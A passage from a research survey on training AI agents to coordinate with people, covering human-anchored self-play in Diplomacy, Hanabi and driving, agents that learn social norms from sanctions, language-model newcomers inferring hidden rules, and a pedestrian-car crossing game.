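Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI agent. Everyone was anonymous, and the participants knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The organisers paid the participants by the hour to reduce the incentive to collude.

Four agents, Diplodocus-Low, Diplodocus-High, BRBot and DORA, played 50 games each. The two Diplodocus agents had trained with different ranges of λ, and BRBot had trained as an approximate best response to the human clone. The table ranks participants who played at least five games by their Elo rating, which accounts for opponents' strength and, here, the starting country. An average player would score about 14%.

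| Participant | Elo rank out of 43 | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. Two people had higher averages but played only one or two games. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The tournament's contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned.

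Tests against a mixed population of other agents give stronger evidence for the anchor. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, compared with 18% for BRBot and 13% for DORA, each with a standard error of about 1 point. An agent that started self-play from a human clone but had no anchor afterwards scored only 15%, and its predictions of human moves got worse as it trained. Starting from human data was therefore not enough, because self-play gradually erased the data's influence.

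Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert praised Diplodocus-Low's cooperation but noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn. One would expect this from an agent that plays for its own score. The tournament is good evidence that Diplodocus can use human conventions to form alliances, but not that it will keep those alliances when betrayal would raise its score.

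Meta's Cicero, published later in 2022, was a more complete Diplomacy agent. It combined a language model with planning that stayed close to human play, and it competed against people in the full game, where players negotiate in writing.

### Hanabi with strangers and experts

Hanabi players share one score, so no one gains from betrayal. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, but a team that makes three wrong plays scores zero. Conventions matter because hints are limited and each reveals only a colour or a rank.

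Hu and colleagues had about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, far more than the small public sample on which the anchored agent had only modest success. They used an anchor at each stage of a three-part method called piKL3:

- **A better model of people.** They cloned the human games, then let a search improve on the clone's moves while staying close to it. The search used a range of λ values to imitate different levels of skill. They trained a new human model on 250,000 games produced in this way.
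- **A partner for that model.** They trained an agent to play well with the improved model. When the agent compared actions, it added λ ln τ(*a*) to the estimated value of each, with λ at 0.1. An action that people take a hundredth as often as another therefore has to be worth 0.46 points more.
- **A check during play.** The finished agent searches before each move, with its own trained policy as the anchor. This is meant to catch disastrous mistakes when a real partner does something that never came up in training.

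The method was expensive. Generating the 250,000 games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

#### Scores with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people with different levels of experience. Each played one game with a human expert they didn't know, one with piKL3 and one with an agent trained without an anchor as the best response to the clone. The researchers hid which partners were artificial. The table has no separate row for the two newcomers.

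| Players | With a human expert | With best response to clone | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Both agents scored higher with this mixed group than the human experts did, but the difference between the agents was well within the margin of error. Experts did best with each other, probably because they shared well-known conventions that were less common in the training games.

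In a further test, experts alternated between the agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and got a perfect score in 32% of games, compared with 21.21 points and 23% with the best response to the clone. The *p*-values were 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for the perfect games, so chance remains a plausible explanation for both differences. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the three parts separately with people, so we can't tell how much of any improvement came from the anchor.

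The researchers compared piKL3's human model with pure cloning only in simulation. Two copies of the clone averaged 19.72 points, while two copies of piKL3's human model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ. No participant played with the clone. The comparison shows that anchored search improves on cloning when a model plays with a copy of itself, but it does not measure the benefit with a human partner.

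Hu and colleagues say the main limitation of piKL3 is that it needs a large collection of human games. Later work on Hanabi has moved towards using fewer human games or none. However, Dizdarević and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to train the human proxies for their 2025 challenge.

### Anchors for driving

For their driving agents, Cornelisse and Vinitsky reversed the order of the two policies in the divergence:

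KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(*a*) ln(τ(*a*)/π(*a*))

The exponential formula doesn't apply to this version. Suppose people always make a move worth 1.0 and never make one worth 1.5. With the Diplomacy penalty, the agent never makes the second move either. With the driving penalty and λ at 0.1, it makes that move 80% of the time. The driving penalty is large when an agent stops doing something that people do, but much smaller when it does something that people never do. It therefore seems less suited to teaching prohibitions, although a neural clone will rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero.

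Cornelisse and Vinitsky report that 93% of their anchored agents reached their goals in the 200 training scenes when a copy of the agent drove every car. In new scenes, the rate was 87% with copies and lower still when the other cars replayed recorded human driving. The penalty made the agents more human-like. In the training scenes, it reduced their average distance from the recorded human paths by about 60%, while the success rate fell by only about 1%.

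Faster simulators and better anchors have since replaced this system. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a large pretrained traffic model as the anchor, along with the Diplomacy version of the penalty and an extra reward for likely human actions. On a standard test of realism in simulated traffic, ordinary self-play scored 0.710, a version of Cornelisse and Vinitsky's method 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The large model alone scored 0.766, but SPACeR's small driving policy simulated about nine times as many scenes per second.

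By 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues could train agents for 20 billion steps in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, whereas the 2024 agents had needed five days for 140 million steps. The new agents also used the driving version of the penalty, with a small clone as the anchor. With 30 minutes of data, they had an at-fault collision rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. Their collisions were also less severe, with 2.0% involving a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 23.3% for ordinary self-play agents.

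The imitation model still scored higher for realism, at 0.755 compared with 0.725, but it was not the safest policy. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

### An anchor from a written instruction

An anchor can also come from a description in words instead of recorded play. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) had a person describe a convention, then used a large language model to turn the description into action probabilities.

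The first experiments used a small game called Say-Select. Alice can see which of five balls are worth 1 point and which lose a point, but Bob can't. Alice says a number, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball he takes goes back on the table, and taking it again loses a point. The natural code is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning found other codes that worked just as well between the trained agents but would baffle a person.

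Hu and Sadigh prompted the language model GPT-J with the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and Alice's latest number. They used the model's probabilities for Bob's possible replies as the anchor. Alice and Bob learned the natural code in all ten runs. GPT-J couldn't predict when Bob should stop, and the instruction didn't mention stopping, so the agents learned that from the reward.

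In Hanabi, one agent was instructed to play cards after a colour hint, and another to play them after a rank hint. The language model GPT-3.5 answered yes or no when asked whether each type of action was suitable, and these answers supplied the anchor. The agents followed their instructions and averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points in self-play, compared with 23.96 for an ordinary agent, so the instruction selected a convention with almost no loss of reward.

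Ten people then played one game in each of three conditions. A lost game is one where the team made three wrong plays.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 9.80 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.80 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.70 | 1 of 10 |

The instruction helped only when the human partner knew it, although ten games are too few to rule out a small difference when the partner didn't. People also had no description of how the ordinary agent played, so some of the benefit might come from having any explanation of a partner's strategy. However, the ordinary agent mixed colour and rank hints, which would make its strategy harder to explain.

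GPT-J and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old. Newer models could probably interpret more detailed instructions, but the human partner would still need to be told what the agreement is. One of the paper's equations also needs correcting before use, because it puts a plus sign before the KL penalty in an objective that the agent should maximise. This would reward the agent for moving away from the anchor. The loss printed after the equation has the correct sign.

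### Does the anchor copy mistakes as well?

People often play badly, so an agent anchored to human play can copy their mistakes. If the usual move in the example is a mistake that loses 0.5 points, an agent with λ at 1 will still make it 85% of the time, while an agent with λ at 0.1 will make it only 6% of the time. Under the formula, an agent should therefore correct large mistakes and keep small ones, with λ setting the threshold between them.

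Cloning can remove some mistakes before the penalty has any effect. If ten players each blunder occasionally but in different ways, the most common move in each position may still be a good one. Jacob and colleagues note that clones of weaker chess players seem to play better than the people they imitate when they mostly choose their most likely moves. The Hanabi games used for cloning averaged 15.88 points, but the clone averaged 19.72 when it played with itself and always chose its most likely action. Choosing the most common move doesn't help with mistakes that most players share, and the clones of strong chess players were weaker than the people they imitated.

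Reinforcement learning and search can correct more of these errors, as the improvement from 19.72 to as much as 22.66 in Hanabi suggests. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed recorded human actions in their driving simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time. Agents anchored to a policy cloned from those actions did so only 2% to 4% of the time in the training scenes. Real drivers don't leave the road as often as the replayed cars did, so most of the replay errors must come from reconstructing the drivers' actions. The agents' improvement is encouraging, but it mostly shows that they can cope with bad data.

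The agents still copied some of the errors. Among replayed cars in new scenes, the clone left the road 19.1% of the time, the anchored agent 9.3% and ordinary self-play 7.0%. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that the off-road rate rose as they strengthened the penalty. The 2026 agents did much better than their anchors, but they still left the road about twice as often as agents trained without human data. It seems the objection is correct but the damage can be small compared with the benefits of coordination.

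An agent can only correct mistakes that lower its reward. The driving rewards depend on reaching a goal without crashing or leaving the road. If most recorded drivers follow too closely and rarely crash, the reward gives the agent little reason to keep a greater distance, and the anchor discourages it from doing so.

Norms that lower the reward are harder to handle, because following them looks like a mistake in a record of moves. Stopping to gather a colleague's papers loses a person 3 points, and so does taking a wrong turning. If both acts are equally common in the recordings, any λ low enough for the agent to stop taking the wrong turning is also low enough for it to walk past the colleague. Distinguishing the norm from the mistake requires other evidence, such as whether anyone objects when a person doesn't stop.

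## Learning what a group approves from who gets punished

Objections are most useful as evidence in mixed-motive games, where temptation can make the approved act uncommon. Suppose that in a busy week seven people in ten walk past a colleague's dropped papers, and most of them are scolded by their colleagues. The scolding is better evidence of what the group approves of than how many people walk past, partly because scolding someone takes effort and may start a quarrel. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) includes such reactions in its definition of norms as patterns of behaviour supported by conventional sanctioning.

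### Punishments as labels

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2023, turned punishments into training labels. Their agent, the Classifier Norm Model, has one neural network that chooses actions and another, the classifier, that predicts which behaviour the group will punish. Several of these agents learn together in a game where each can zap others nearby with a punishing beam:

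1. Whenever one agent is in range of another, the program records what the first agent sees and whether it zaps. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives these records.
2. Each agent trains its own classifier on the records, using the cross-entropy loss, to predict from a single image whether a zap will follow.
3. Each agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the game reward plus a term for punishing in line with the group.

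The extra term depends on the classifier's score for the scene:

- +α if the agent zaps and the score is at least 0.5
- -β if the agent zaps and the score is below 0.5
- 0 if the agent doesn't zap

Vinitsky and colleagues give an agent a reward of α for punishing in line with the group's pattern and a penalty of β for punishing against it. They set α to 0.2 and β to 0.4 in one game, and α to 1 and β to 2 in another, so the penalty is twice the reward in both. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* reports that people also adjust their punishments after watching others.

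The extra term rewards agents for enforcing the norm but not for following it. An agent complies only because it loses reward when it is zapped. In the corridor, an agent loses 3 points by stopping to help. If it would lose 5 points from a scolding, this kind of agent will stop only when it expects a more than 60% chance of being scolded for not stopping.

Artificial agents issued all the sanctions in these experiments. Vinitsky and colleagues propose using sanctions from people too, such as human drivers honking at self-driving cars or customers leaving one-star reviews. They suggest that a database of such events could help cars adapt to local customs.

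Labels drawn from human behaviour would probably be less reliable than those from the games. A driver may honk as a warning, and someone who keeps quiet may disapprove but not want an argument. Even in the games, an agent can zap a rival to reach a berry first, and the program still records this as disapproval.

### How a bandwagon starts

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant them in another colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Each colour grows faster when there is more of it. By the game's growth formula, a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field split equally between the three colours. The agents therefore need to agree on a colour, but they disagree about which is best, and each would rather eat than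 plant.

An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can recognise free-riders. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

The second game is similar. Agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group cleans up mainly one of two types of pollution. If the agents clean both equally, the work is wasted.

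Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups with and without the classifier, training both with the reinforcement-learning algorithm A3C. They ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to fill more than half of the field on average, and agents in the pollution game concentrated on one type of pollution. Collective reward rose in both games, even after counting the reward agents lost when zapped. The amount of zapping stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in the pollution game, so the agents gained by changing how they used zaps, not by zapping less.

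The researchers call the mechanism a bandwagon effect, in which the classifier magnifies weak patterns in the agents' early, random behaviour. The way the classifier is trained helps explain how. Suppose agents zap red planters 2% of the time and blue planters 1% of the time. With an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the classifier would give scores of about 0.02 and 0.01, so agents would be penalised for every zap.

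The paper's training procedure instead gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight. If red and blue planters are equally common, the scores become 0.57 and 0.40. Agents then receive a reward for zapping red planters and a penalty for zapping blue ones. They zap red planters more, which widens the difference in the next records, and agents learn to plant blue. A chance difference thus becomes a norm, even though 98% of onlookers ignored red planters at first.

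The classifier soon predicted zaps with high accuracy, but this was partly self-fulfilling, because agents earned rewards for making its predictions come true.

Vinitsky and colleagues also changed parts of the design in the pollution game:

- They normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, collective reward rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it being punished and forgets that it was wrong.
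- When each agent learned only from the sanctions it observed itself, groups did better than the baseline but worse than groups with public records.
- Setting α and β to the same value, 0.9, reduced collective reward slightly, but it stayed above the baseline.

The classifier takes only one image as input, so it can learn only norms whose violation leaves a visible sign, such as an agent's colour. It could not learn a norm against walking past the papers, for example, because a colleague who did so looks like anyone else a minute later.

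### A poisonous berry and a harmless taboo

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied an earlier step, how agents learn to enforce a rule that the program has already fixed. Eight agents at a time gather berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent eats it, its further berries are worth only 1 point each. The delay makes the cause hard to identify, and groups without any taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

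In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry gives the agent a mark that others can see. An agent that is zapped loses 35 points, whether or not it is marked. The punisher gains 15 points if the target is marked and loses 20 if it isn't. In a third condition, berries of one harmless colour are also taboo, and eating them leads to the same mark. Köster and colleagues call this taboo a silly rule.

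With these numbers, if we ignore the time spent aiming, an agent gains on average from punishing only when the target is marked more than 57% of the time (20/35). Eating the harmless taboo berry increases its reward on average unless the chance of punishment exceeds about 11% (4/35). Enforcement therefore has to become fairly accurate before agents have much reason to comply.

In roughly this order, the agents stopped zapping unmarked agents, got better at hitting marked ones, and began eating fewer taboo berries.

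Agents with two taboos committed more violations and punished more early on than agents with one. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many colours were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice the silly rule gave agents at punishing and at avoiding punishment. Some groups with one taboo relapsed into zapping unmarked agents, but no groups with two did.

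The extra taboo improved collective reward only in the middle of training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the improvement was statistically significant in the third and fourth after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a correct punishment leaves the group with 20 fewer points overall, which offsets some of the benefit of avoiding poison. The abstract of the version published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, makes the broader claim that the additional taboo "further improves overall returns", but the preprint's results support this only for part of training.

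The benefit tended to be larger when more berry colours or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven. The experiment also made punishment profitable, so it doesn't explain why people would punish a stranger when they usually have to give something up to do so.

### Inferring rules from what others give up

Agents can also learn norms without seeing any punishment. In the experiments by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, an agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 5%. It assumes that the other agents know the rules and mostly follow them while pursuing their own rewards. If another agent passes up a reward that a self-interested agent would usually take, a rule may explain why.

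The learner updates each rule separately, using Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × *P*(action | rule) / *P*(action | no rule)

The learner calculates the probabilities by planning. It estimates the value Q of each action to the agent it is watching, with and without the rule, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q).

Suppose a neighbour can take an apple worth 1 point from someone else's land or leave it for 0, and that breaking the rule against taking it loses 1 point. Without the rule, the neighbour leaves the apple with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or 27%. With the rule, both choices are worth 0, so the neighbour leaves it 50% of the time. Seeing the neighbour leave the apple therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86.

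The odds that the rule exists start at 1 to 19. After one observed act of restraint the probability is 8.9%, and after ten it is 96.3%. The learner follows a rule once its probability reaches 95%, so ten acts are enough. A theft then multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.73, or 0.68, which lowers the probability to 94.7%, just below the threshold. One more act of restraint would raise it above 95% again.

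Restraint counts for more when the temptation is greater. If the apple were worth 3 points, leaving it would multiply the odds by 2.5.

#### What the agents learned

The test world combined apple orchards, private territories and a river that the agents had to keep clean. Three experienced agents followed five rules. For example, they stayed away from apples on other agents' land, and the agent in the cleaner's role cleaned the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated this 13 times.

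By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the true rules. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were true, so it had learned about four true rules and nine false ones. Some of the false rules were close variants of true ones, such as cleaning the river at a different pollution level. Others covered situations that never arose. The agents kept the river clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving at that level was forbidden. This mistake is harmless until the river gets that dirty, when an agent that obeyed the rule couldn't go and clean it.

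The newcomer also failed to learn that the farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist.

Groups that practised all five rules earned more in total than groups with none, and fewer of their apple fields became barren. In another test, newcomers replaced older agents as they died. A prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. This was partly because only two of the six agents had each role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from.

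#### Comparison with a trained classifier

| | Classifier Norm Model | Bayesian rule learning |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Which behaviour gets zapped | What others do or avoid doing |
| Given in advance | Which acts count as punishment | 68 possible rules and a model of the world and other agents |
| Experience | At least 50 million steps | 300 steps |
| What the agent learns | A score for each scene | Explicit rules, each with a probability |
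| Reason to comply | Avoiding punishment | A built-in cost for breaking a rule |

The difference in speed is not a fair measure of the two learning methods. The Classifier Norm Model starts from raw images, and its agents have to learn how to move, eat and aim while they learn the norm. The Bayesian learner can already plan, and its list of candidate rules includes the true ones. It couldn't learn a rule that the designer had left off the list. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the Bayesian learner needs more computation at each step.

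A person can read the Bayesian learner's rules and delete a mistaken one, as with the ownership rules that Tan and colleagues' robot learned. Correcting the classifier would require new examples and more training, but the classifier can use any visible pattern, including one that nobody thought to put into words.

A model could combine the two kinds of evidence, since a sanction both indicates that a rule exists and gives agents a reason to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions to their model but didn't test this.

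### When the group settles on a bad norm

An objection to learning from sanctions is that groups also punish people for breaking pointless or harmful rules. Groups can come to do this without anyone intending it, as in the berry game. No agent prefers blue berries, but many of the groups that Vinitsky and colleagues trained ended with mostly blue fields.

In this game, the bandwagon produces a worse norm than the group could have had, but one that is still better than no agreement. If agents eat everything that grows, an all-blue field earns two thirds as many points as an all-red or all-green one, but roughly twice as many as an even mixture. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that other games may turn out differently, and that in some their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

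Agents can learn useless rules even without sanctions. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three Bayesian learners together with no established rules, they converged on shared rules by watching one another, and many of these did no good. In 6 of 13 runs (46%, though the paper's table gives 0.46%), for example, the agents came to believe that they mustn't move while facing east. Each agent tried out possible rules, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rules existed. The researchers attribute this to the agents' built-in motivation to comply, because it didn't depend on whether a rule was useful.

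The silly-rules experiment gives only limited support for arbitrary norms. The extra taboo covered one harmless colour out of 24, so agents gave up little by obeying it, and practice with it could help them with an important rule. Köster and colleagues did not test a harmful taboo.

A single agent joining a large human group is probably less likely to start a bandwagon, because its sanctions are a small part of the evidence. The risk grows if many copies of the same agent join. A designer could reduce the risk by using a learned norm to guide the agent's own behaviour, without rewarding the agent for punishing others. The agent would still follow a harmful norm that people already enforced, since neither learning method checks whether a norm benefits anyone.

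### Language models as newcomers

More recent studies test whether agents built on large language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from how a group reacts. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or other small world where everyone else knows a hidden rule. The 50 rules are arbitrary, covering matters such as which door to use or what shape a queue should take, so that the models can't rely on manners learned from text. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a visible red cross, and the newcomer also loses reward for breaking it.

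The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule and describe it in words. It then faces tests in new situations where the shortest route always breaks the rule. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer completes its task without any violations. The table gives the success rates in the layout where the newcomer learned the rule.

| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
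| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch, better of two versions | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that most of the difficulty lies in discovering the rule. The human figure is less useful for comparison because the researchers kept only the best result. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, so each rule had about four attempts. An average person would presumably score lower.

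The models learned mainly from their own punishments. Their beliefs improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents mustn't come within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this belief while others broke the supposed rule 173 times without punishment, and revised it only when it was punished itself. At the rate in the apple example, eight unpunished violations would have lowered a Bayesian learner's belief from 95% to below 50%.

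Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. This raised its success rate on new rules of the same type only from 0% to 13.7%, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made the sanction less informative. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents, which share their reasoning only if its messages follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response." Newcomers that had only a memory of earlier debates largely failed to follow the rules, even when they used a frontier model. Adding a separate component to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages helped, but the results varied widely between rules and models.

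Punishment alone may also not be enough. *Punish and Voice* found that, in a game where players contribute to a shared fund, punishment increased cooperation when it was combined with a message about the norm.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol or a made-up word. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best also copied the most habits. They kept copying even when the researchers penalised unnecessary copying. Newcomers with components designed to pay attention to sanctions copied somewhat less.

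In a similar test, Li and colleagues added an unenforced habit to eight of the worlds where GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded every time. The model still scored perfectly in six and never mistook the habit for the rule. However, these were its eight best worlds, and the red crosses made violations much easier to identify than a refusal to reply does.

A newcomer that copies everything may look as if it has learned the norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes the related point that different social processes can produce similar behaviour in groups of language-model agents. If established members always follow the norm and their other habits together, a newcomer can't tell them apart by watching. It has to drop one habit at a time and see whether anyone objects. This does little harm in a simulated debate, but a self-driving car can't safely learn the rules of the road by breaking them.

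## Turning the norms of road crossing into measurable terms

Researchers can study the rules of the road more safely by recording people in a game where players who crash only lose points. Yang, Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University did this in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, a preprint from July 2026. They looked for what the best games had in common, expressed it as three principles, and used these to guide language models and a reinforcement-learning agent.

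### The crossing game

One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on straight paths that cross at a right angle. The players can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. On average, the pedestrian starts 15 metres from the crossing point at 1.5 metres per second, and the car starts 30 metres away at 3 metres per second. If both hold those speeds, they reach the crossing point together after ten seconds and crash.

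Each player starts with 50 points and loses 16.7 points for every second spent changing speed, up to 50 in total. The first to cross gets another 50. In a crash, the pedestrian scores -150 and the car -100, whatever they had before.

Suppose the pedestrian accelerates for one second, which is enough to reach top speed, and the car holds its speed. The pedestrian crosses first and scores 83, and the car scores 50. Each player would prefer to go first, but giving way is much better than crashing. If neither can change their mind later, the pedestrian should try to go first only when the chance that the car will also try is below 14%. The car's penalty is smaller, so its limit is 18%.

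Yang and colleagues recruited 96 adults and put them in 32 groups of three. In each round, two members played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. Each group played 108 rounds, which produced 3,456 games between people. Starting positions and speeds varied so that one player sometimes had a head start.

The researchers hid the pairings to discourage people from returning favours. This keeps the games independent but excludes a norm that can matter on real roads. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) warns that adding machines to human groups could unintentionally suppress such helpful norms. In the games with hidden pairings, participants' pay also depended on how their total score ranked, which gave them some reason to want others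 to score less.

The researchers sorted the games into seven categories by joint score and by who crossed first. The first two categories contain the best games, and the seventh presumably contains the crashes, where nobody crossed first. When the players avoid a crash, exactly one gets the bonus, so the joint score is 150 minus the points both players lost by changing speed. A crash gives a joint score of -250. The best games are therefore those in which the players avoided a crash with little speeding up or braking, regardless of who gave way.

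### Outcome predictability

In good games, it soon becomes clear who will go first. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a neural network that processes observations in order. It uses the most recent second of play to estimate the probabilities that the pedestrian will cross first, that the car will, or that they will crash. For training, they labelled each moment with the outcome of its game.

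The uncertainty of a forecast is its entropy, measured in bits:

h = -Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*. The table gives two made-up forecasts.

| Forecast | Pedestrian first | Car first | Crash | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Unclear | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.52 |

The maximum is 1.58 bits, when all three outcomes are equally likely. Yang and colleagues call this quantity game entropy and add it up over time. In high-quality games, the total usually stays below 5.27. A game that stayed at 1.52 bits would pass that level after 3.5 seconds, and one that stayed at 0.54 bits would pass it after 9.7 seconds. The average game lasted 6.2 seconds.

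Before calculating the entropy, the program divides the network's logits by 4 to smooth out brief fluctuations. This would turn the clear forecast into 52%, 28% and 20%, with an entropy of 1.47. The published values are therefore better for comparing games than for judging how uncertain any one forecast was.

Low entropy isn't always good, because the entropy is also zero when the network predicts a crash with certainty. Predictability needs to be combined with a measure of whether the predicted outcome is acceptable.

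### Value alignment

Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from psychology for how much someone cares about another person's payoff compared with their own. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, asked people six questions about dividing money with someone else, then converted the average amounts into an angle:

SVO = arctan((average for other - 50) / (average for self - 50))

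Someone who always chooses the most equal division has an angle of about 37°. The angle is between about -8° and 8° for someone who always takes as much as possible, and about 61° for someone who always gives as much as possible. When Murphy and colleagues repeated the test a week later, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* (2022), de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra tested people monthly for half a year to examine the usual assumption that the measure captures a stable trait.

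Designers can build such an angle into an agent's reward. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives a car that meets pedestrians the reward

U = cos(φ) × U_self + sin(φ) × U_other

where φ is the SVO angle. At 0° the car is selfish, and at 45° it weighs both parties equally. In the corridor with the dropped papers, stopping to help costs the agent 3 points. If the help is worth 6 points to the colleague, an agent with this reward will stop when its angle is above 27°. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) instead gives each agent a target angle for how rewards should be divided, and bases an extra reward on how far the actual division is from the target.

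Yang and colleagues use the term differently. They calculate each player's angle from moment to moment using only speeds. A player who is slow compared with the other gets a high angle, which they interpret as yielding, and a fast player gets a low one. They found that in good games the two angles add up to about 90°, and concluded that successful pairs combine an assertive player with an accommodating one.

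Their formula doesn't quite support this interpretation. Put both players' speeds on a common scale by doubling the pedestrian's. Let *a* be one player's average speed so far, *b* the other's, and *d* the amount by which the first player's current speed exceeds the human average. The printed formula then becomes

tan(θ) = exp(*b* - *a* - *d*)

For the other player, the tangent is exp(*a* - *b* - *d*′). When the two tangents are multiplied, *a* and *b* cancel, leaving exp(-*d* - *d*′). Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to 90° exactly when their tangents multiply to 1, so the sum is 90° whenever the players' current speeds average out to the human average, whether or not either player is giving way.

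For example, suppose the pedestrian has averaged one unit more than the car and both are now moving at the human average. Their angles are 20° and 70°, which fits the idea of complementary roles. Two players who have always moved at the human average have angles of 45° each, which also add up to 90°, but they will crash if they start from a balanced position.

The sum therefore measures the overall pace of the game. It probably correlates with the quality of the results, since a low sum means the players are going fast and a high sum means both are hesitating. But speed is weak evidence of how much a player cares about the other, because a slow player may be generous, frightened or distracted.

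### Advantage awareness

The third principle is that the player with the advantage should go first. Starting position and starting speed both affected the outcomes of the human games, and position had the stronger effect. Yang and colleagues turned this principle into two instructions in the prompts for language models, without giving advantage a numerical score. During the first second, a player should accelerate if they are closer or faster, and otherwise hold their speed. After that, the car should be more assertive and the pedestrian more willing to yield, because a crash is worse for the pedestrian.

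This principle determines who does what when two players are otherwise alike. Two copies of an agent succeed in the corridor by doing the same thing, but at the crossing they must act differently, so they need a difference between them that both can see.

### Prompts tested on recorded moments

Yang and colleagues first tested five language models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. They gave each one four versions of the prompt:

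- Base explains the game and asks for a target speed.
- SCoT also asks the model to predict the other player's movements first.
- RA adds to Base that the model has a risk-averse personality and fears a crash more than it wants to win.
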